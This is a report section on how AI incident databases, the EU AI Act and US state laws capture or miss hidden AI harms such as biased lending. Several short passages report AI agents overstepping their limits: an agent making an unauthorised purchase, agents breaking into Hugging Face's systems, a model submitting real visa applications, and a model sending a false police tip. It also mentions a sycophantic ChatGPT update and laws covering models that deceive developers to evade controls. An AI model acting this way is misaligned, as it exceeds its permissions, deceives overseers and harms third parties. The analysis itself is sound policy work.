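The table shows what the databases contain on three of the six hidden harms described earlier. It also includes a case about Uber drivers, because that case came from a court.

| Case | Database record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Health-risk algorithm | AI Incident Database, Incident 124, dated 24 October 2019 | Researchers, through news coverage of their study |
| Instacart price tests | OECD monitor, dated 8 March 2026 | Journalists, after an investigation by campaigners and volunteers |
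| Michigan's MiDAS fraud system | AI Incident Database, which holds a press report | Journalists |
| Uber drivers accused of fraud | AI Incident Database, Incident 355, dated 7 July 2018 | Victims, through a lawsuit |

The Uber drivers were the only victims who supplied a source. According to the AI Incident Database, they alleged that automated systems had wrongly accused them of fraud and that they then lost their work without a right to appeal. Like the people MiDAS accused, they knew that something had happened to them. The hospital's patients were unaware that anything had happened, and the database's *Incident 124* page is based on seven articles that followed the researchers' study.

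Incident 124 is dated to the study's publication, although the patient data were from 2013 to 2015. Under the editors' guide, editors should use the date when harm first occurred, and a publication date only as a last resort. A chart of incidents by year would therefore show this harm at least four years too late.

The OECD's record of Instacart's tests, *AI-Driven Dynamic Pricing Leads to Consumer Harm and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026), is also late and not very accurate. It is dated more than two months after Instacart ended the tests, and combines them with news of proposed laws in Rhode Island and Pennsylvania. Its AI-generated summary describes the pricing as using personal data, which the investigators' results did not support.

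In June 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Instacart* page did not list the price tests, though the database could have an entry under another name. The page's only incident was a grocery order that OpenAI's Operator agent placed in February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, had asked the agent to compare prices, and it spent $31.43 without his consent. He could see the charge, knew which system had made it and could tell his readers. A raw count would include this order and the hospital software as one incident each.

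These lookups are weak evidence of how many hidden harms the databases miss, because all four cases had already attracted publicity. A fairer test would take harms found without press coverage, such as problems that bank examiners identify in confidence, and check how many have an entry.

Comparing the databases with each other would not show how many harms they all miss. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. If one database held 100 hiring harms, another held 80 and 40 were in both, the same method would give a total of 200 (100 × 80 / 40). But the method assumes that every harm could appear in each database, and that appearing in one does not affect its chance of appearing in the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on many of the same news sources, so the estimate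 would leave out harms that no newspaper covered.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The three factors that a raw count mixes together multiply:

entries = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a harm gets an entry

Suppose that use of a system triples, each use becomes half as dangerous, and journalists become twice as likely to report any harm. The number of database entries triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), even though each use is safer. The count can also fail to rise when a hidden harm increases. If employers double their use of a faulty screening tool and nobody notices the harm, the count stays at zero.

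Contributors can also raise the incident count by adding old cases. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's front page included a case involving a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest was reported in October 2022.

The OECD describes its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* as an "automated media discourse monitor", and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. Dividing by the amount of AI news is a reasonable way to correct for general interest in AI, but it does not correct for how many people use AI. The share could also fall just because newspapers print more about AI companies' stock prices.

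### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using direct measurements if they exist, indirect data if they don't, and expert judgement as a last resort. If the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest, the analyst gives no estimate.

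The two trends determine which of four categories the harm falls into. It is "escalating" if harm per exposure is rising and exposure is not falling, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is not. When exposure is falling, the harm is "concentrating" if harm per exposure is steady or rising, and "receding" if harm per exposure is also falling. If either trend is too uncertain, the harm is "unclassifiable".

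Their example, also used in the first section, is harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in the United States. The measures differ widely on how much worse 2025 was than 2024.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database: entries about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database: harms counted across all matching entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
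| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| OECD monitor: individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

The increase in the third row comes almost entirely from two entries. A language model read each entry and estimated how many harms it described. The 12 entries for 2025 were six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite entries, which describe a general problem rather than one event. One composite was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and another on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms.

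OpenAI's statement was about users who may be suicidal, whether or not ChatGPT answered them badly. Counting those users as harmed seems to confuse exposure with harm, the mistake the framework is meant to prevent. Of the OECD's 77 entries, only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composites.

Mengesha and colleagues' estimates suggest that chatbots became safer per conversation. About 60% of the relevant conversations were harmful in 2024 (2.4 million out of 4 million), compared with 33% in 2025 (4 million out of 12 million). They therefore classify the harm as mitigating, although the number of harmful conversations rose because people had three times as many relevant conversations. When they allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, the harm was mitigating in 59% of simulations, escalating in 10% and unclassifiable in 32%.

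The estimated fall in harm per conversation depends heavily on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. Based on that assessment, the researchers assumed that 60% of responses from every company's chatbots were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. If OpenAI's tests underestimated undesirable responses from its newer models, or if its competitors improved more slowly, the real fall was smaller.

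Even a rough estimate of this kind requires a company to publish some data. The equivalent for hiring would be an estimate of how many applicants screening software wrongly rejects each year. Employers do not generally publish that number or the number of applicants screened, and the incident databases would supply at most a handful of cases, so an analyst probably could not give an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some harms are too diffuse or private for incident reports, and recommend surveys and data from providers instead.

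### What the databases are for

The databases' creators do not claim to measure how common AI harms are. The AI Incident Database's goal is to make similar incidents less likely to happen again, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). According to its website, readers should treat the database as representative of "public incidents", meaning those covered by the popular or research press. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure, and not to take a lack of records as evidence that a sector has no incidents. The OECD also acknowledges that its monitor probably contains only a subset of incidents.

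One well-documented case can be enough to prevent a repeat. A developer of hospital software who reads Incident 124 can learn that predicted cost is a poor stand-in for medical need, without knowing how many other products have the same flaw. The AI Incident Database is modelled on aviation, where, according to the database, safety improvements have cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. But plane crashes are obvious, whereas the hospital used its software for years without noticing the bias. Developers can learn from the database only about the kinds of failure that somebody has already found and published.

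## Would proposed reporting rules catch them?

AI incident databases rely on journalists and researchers to find harms. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have instead told companies to report certain incidents, and researchers have proposed new channels for the public. All of these rules and proposals depend on someone noticing the harm, but they differ in who that is.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

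Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
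- serious harm to property or the environment.

Breaches of fundamental rights are the most relevant category for hidden harms because they include unlawful discrimination. A hiring tool that unlawfully disadvantages women could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone, and the definition sets no minimum number of victims.

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so. The final deadline is 15 days, shortened to ten for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly one that harms people in several EU countries. A biased hiring tool used across Europe could therefore fall under the two-day deadline, but each of these periods starts only when the provider or deployer becomes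 aware of the incident.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet because it depends on the Act's high-risk rules, which have been delayed. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed those rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards, and standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Act also generally exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date until their design changes significantly, so a lender that keeps using an old scoring model could remain outside Article 73 for years.

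### A company that doesn't look has nothing to report

Suppose a lender that approves 60% of applicants from every ethnic group installs a new scoring model. The new model approves 42% of applicants from one group, which makes up a tenth of all applicants, and 62% of everyone else. The overall approval rate is still 60% (0.1 × 42% + 0.9 × 62%). Out of 10,000 applicants, 180 fewer people in the smaller group get a loan, but a manager who checks only the overall rate sees no change. Neither the lender nor the provider becomes aware of an incident, so the 15-day reporting period never begins.

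The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance would not necessarily help. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, it counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents. But the lender's model might be as accurate overall as the old one, because better decisions about most applicants can offset worse decisions about a few.

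The Digital Omnibus allows but does not require deployers to use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if no other data would work, and they must delete the data afterwards. Employers never needed this permission to compare outcomes by sex or age, which EU law does not treat as sensitive in the same way. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, including a voluntary template. It could use the template to ask for outcomes by group.

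Providers can sometimes look for these harms more effectively than deployers because they can combine data from many customers. Detecting a gap between acceptance rates of 50% and 40% takes about 385 people in each group, according to the formula for paired testing. An employer with 40 applicants from one of the groups could easily miss the gap, while a provider with 50 such customers would have 2,000 applicants from that group to study. The provider would need its customers to share their applicants' outcomes and characteristics.

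Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that companies may be unable to detect some diffuse harms, in which case detection relies entirely on reports from the people affected. For the lender, the reverse seems true. It could find the gap by comparing two approval rates, but none of the 180 people can see it from a refusal letter.

Some of the harms described earlier would fall outside Article 73 even if a company knew about them. The Act's list of high-risk uses could cover a benefits system like Michigan's, if that system counted as AI, but it leaves out Facebook's housing adverts and Instacart's price tests. A decision can also be wrong without breaching anyone's fundamental rights. The applicant marked down by software for a year of caring might have a claim of indirect sex discrimination, because women do more unpaid care, but an applicant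 marked down for an unusual CV layout probably would not.

### Catastrophes and loss of control

The American rules set much higher thresholds. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models, to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this results in death or injury
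- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

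A loan-scoring model could wrongly reject a million applicants without causing a critical safety incident, and it would be far too small to count as a frontier model. Even a conspicuous event can fall below a reporting threshold. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify EU authorities.

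*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the US federal government began to set up its own incident-reporting process in October 2026. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and assigned a Pentagon official to design a way to do so. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

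Anthropic had just disclosed a good example, in which a model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. By contrast, the hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs would not have caused a control incident, because it took no uninstructed action. It predicted costs, as its developers had built it to do. Nobody should expect these American rules to reveal biased lending, but it would be unfair to call them failures for that, because the people who wrote them were worried about other dangers.

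Companies can also be slow to notice their own models' behaviour. In July 2026, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

### Complaining under Article 85

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with "grounds to consider" that somebody has infringed the Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page explains. The authority must take complaints into account in its work.

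Organisations also have this right, and complainants do not have to be victims. A trade union could complain about a hiring tool on behalf of applicants who suspect nothing. So could someone like Rachel Goodman, the lawyer who realised how advertisers could misuse Facebook's racial categories.

A refused borrower would find it harder to complain, because she needs grounds to think that someone broke the Act, and believing the refusal was unfair is not enough. She might have grounds if she learned that the lender used a high-risk system without informing her, but the duty to inform her does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Like New York's hiring law, Article 85 mostly covers complaints about broken rules, which are hard for an applicant to observe. A woman who never sees a job advert has even less evidence that a rule was broken.

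### Collecting reports about one system

Dai and colleagues propose a different kind of channel, which they call aggregated individual reporting. An organisation collects reports about one AI system from the people the system affects, combines them over time, and acts if certain patterns emerge. The organisation could be the company that runs the system, a customer that uses it, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

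In the lending example, a non-profit collects reports about the loan algorithm at "Bank X". Any applicant can report suspected discrimination and give demographic details. If the reports suggest that the bank refuses financially healthy Black applicants at a higher rate, the non-profit gathers evidence for a possible lawsuit. Because all the reports concern one system, the non-profit can compare them with the number and make-up of the bank's applicants, using tests like those described earlier.

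Dai and colleagues argue that individual reports reveal problems developers did not think to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Many serious faults are less entertaining or affect fewer people, so complaints about them would not spread on social media this way, but a formal reporting channel might catch them.

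They also argue that reports lead to action only if somebody combines them. Officials continually monitor the US vaccine database for side effects that people report unusually often, while the CFPB passes each complaint to the company concerned. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from insights from the CFPB's database. That may understate its value, since the journalist Jacobs wrote that complaint narratives had helped federal investigators spot problems.

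Most of Dai and colleagues' examples involve people who can judge the system's output. ChatGPT's users read its replies, and clinicians who give a hospital feedback on software that writes up appointments can compare its notes with what the patient said. They know of no public channel of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so nobody has shown that one would work for loan refusals.

### Testing the idea on people who do not know what judged them

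A borrower could report a refusal without knowing that an algorithm had made it, as long as she knew she had applied to Bank X, because the non-profit has already linked the channel to the bank's algorithm. The man who blames a caseworker for his lost housing benefit could do the same if a channel existed for the software at his benefit office. The design can therefore handle misattributed harms better than an incident database can.

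Catching these harms becomes harder if several banks use the same algorithm, since a borrower may not know that her bank is one of them. The non-profit would need a list of the banks and when each started using it. Dai and colleagues suggest offering people a chance to report straight after they deal with a system. A link in every refusal letter would do this, but somebody would have to persuade or require the banks to include it.

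The borrower still has to suspect that something went wrong, and most people who accept a refusal would ignore the link. The non-profit could instead ask every refused applicant to fill in a short form, whether or not she suspects anything. In the invented hiring example from the first section, a regulator received 25 complaints from 10,000 wrongly rejected applicants. If 5% of those applicants filled in a form, the regulator would receive 500 forms.

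But it would also receive forms from people whom the employer had rejected fairly. If there were 90,000 of them and 5% responded, they would add 4,500 forms. A group that made up 10% of the fairly rejected and 17% of the wrongly rejected would then send 535 of the 5,000 forms (0.10 × 4,500 + 0.17 × 500), or 10.7%. That is only 1.07 times its share of the fairly rejected, so a test with a threshold of 1.2 would miss the over-representation. The form would have to include questions about qualifications so that an analyst could pick out strong applicants, which would make the exercise look more like an audit than a complaint system.

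Dai and colleagues' design does not help someone who was never shown an advert, because she has nothing to report. But FairFare, a project they praise, suggests a way round this. It collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers to calculate average rates, and its results have influenced legislation. Similarly, volunteers could share every job advert they see online, and researchers could compare what each age group was shown, even if no volunteer had noticed a problem. If a platform showed a certain advert to 4% of younger volunteers and 2% of older ones, the researchers would need about 1,140 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the gap. They would also have to check that the two groups were equally likely to be looking for that kind of work.

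Such projects are hard to fund. Dai and colleagues point out that foundations fund many outside audits and that the auditors often stop operating. UberCheats, a browser extension they say was once praised, no longer exists. A company that runs its own reporting channel has more money and better data, but it can keep the findings to itself.

### Wider proposals

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws lessons from nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Wei and Heim suggest giving different groups their own reporting channels, because each sees different things. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of worker. One study estimated that airlines and others report 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At least ten other systems supplement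 the main system for reporting these collisions. The collisions tend to leave evidence that pilots or ground staff can find, unlike a biased refusal.

People also tend to complain to the business they dealt with. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A refused borrower who complains will therefore probably complain to the bank. China already requires companies that provide generative AI to the public to let users report problems. A regulator might learn more by requiring banks to count complaints about refusals and share the totals than from its own form.

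Wei and Heim confine their proposals to general-purpose AI, so the proposals would not cover a lender's specialised scoring model. They also found that most reporting systems do not handle accidents and rights violations together, perhaps because people rather than machines used to commit the violations. The AI Act is unusual in putting both under one definition.

GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents, more reliable ways to identify which AI agent took an action, rules on what data developers must keep, and follow-up to make sure developers fix the problem. These recommendations are for frontier models, but a similar rule on keeping data could stop lenders from deleting old scoring models that an investigator might need.

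Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law for basing coverage on the resources needed to train a model. They would rather base it on a system's autonomy, the tools it can use and the context of its use. They also want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, because the developer of a freely downloadable model cannot see what happens to it. They focus mainly on AI agents, but judging systems by context could also cover a small model used to decide who gets a loan.

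*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025), a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a voluntary national hub for incident reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a shared framework for many reporting bodies and suggests that an investigation board could look for the causes of significant incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) would extend Article 73 to every type of incident and have governments support independent databases, partly to check companies' reports. A wider definition of "incident" would cover harms like Instacart's price tests, which the company knew it was running. But neither a wider definition nor a voluntary hub would detect a gap in approval rates that nobody had measured.

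### Objections to reporting rules

Companies may object to the cost. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a company pays only when an adverse event occurs, that governments can ask for less paperwork about minor events, and that reporting can prevent expensive recalls. There is some evidence of benefits from data-breach reporting. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that identity-theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. But the California report's argument about cost works better for crashes than for hidden bias, because the main expense of finding bias is monitoring, which a company must pay for whether or not it finds anything. US lenders already pay for this monitoring, so large firms can evidently afford it.

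A low threshold could also overwhelm regulators. If a lender wrongly refuses 5,000 people a year and each refusal counts as an incident, it would have to file about 14 reports a day. A single report on the whole pattern would be more useful and take less work. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because existing definitions do not settle whether harm that one model causes to many people is one incident or many. The choice matters because a single wrongful refusal may look too minor to report.

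Vague thresholds, by contrast, let companies avoid reporting. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to the study Wei and Heim cite.

Companies also fear exposing trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) acknowledges that this can cause under-reporting and points to European aviation rules, which combine compulsory reports with the removal of identifying details and a promise not to punish honest mistakes. It also recommends replacing written accounts with fairly broad categories to protect privacy. Without the written accounts, unexpected symptoms would be harder to find, and merging small categories could hide, for example, a problem that affects only blind applicants.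 Regulators could keep the full accounts and publish only the categories.

Liability is the hardest objection to answer. EU authorities can take measures such as a product recall within seven days of receiving a report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Hoefer notes that a candid report also helps anyone suing the company, because it records what the company knew and when. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and honestly. This has worked in aviation, where NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential scheme that has received over two million reports since 1975. But a similar scheme for US railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so protection does not guarantee that companies will take part.

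Liability can discourage companies from measuring hidden discrimination as well as from reporting it. A lender that compares approval rates by ethnicity may create evidence against itself and start the 15-day deadline, and it can avoid both by never checking. Legal protection for reports would not change this unless it also covered companies that look for a gap and fix it, but that wider protection could make it harder for victims to win compensation. Lawmakers could avoid this trade-off by requiring companies to make the comparison, since they could then no longer protect themselves by not checking.

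### Two people and four designs

The last two rows of the table apply each design to two women. One applies for a loan, and the lender's software wrongly refuses her because it is biased against her ethnic group. She receives an ordinary refusal letter. The other never sees a job advert because an advertising system doesn't show it to her on account of her age.

| | Complaint systems | News-based databases | Company reporting duties | Aggregated individual reporting |
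|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice? | The victim or another complainant | Usually a journalist or researcher | The provider or deployer | Someone the system affects |
| Must the report name AI? | Usually not, but in effect yes under Article 85 | Yes | Yes | No, if the organiser has linked the channel to the system |
| Threshold | Often low; Article 85 needs grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | A documented harm or near miss | A breach of fundamental rights or worse in the EU; catastrophe or loss of control under the state laws | A pattern across many reports |
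| Is exposure known? | Rarely | No | Yes, if the company keeps records | Sometimes, but outsiders need the company's data or public records |
| Can the public see the reports? | Varies; the CFPB publishes counts but no new narratives | Yes | Generally not, because they go to officials | The organiser decides |
| The refused borrower | Detected only if she or others suspect something and complain | Detected only if someone publishes evidence of the bias | Detected in the EU if the lender or provider compares ethnic groups; not covered by the US rules | Detected only if enough people like her report |
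| The woman never shown the advert | Not detected, unless an outsider investigates and complains | Detected only after someone tests the adverts | Detected in the EU if the platform compares age groups; not covered by the US rules | Not detected, unless volunteers share all the adverts they see |
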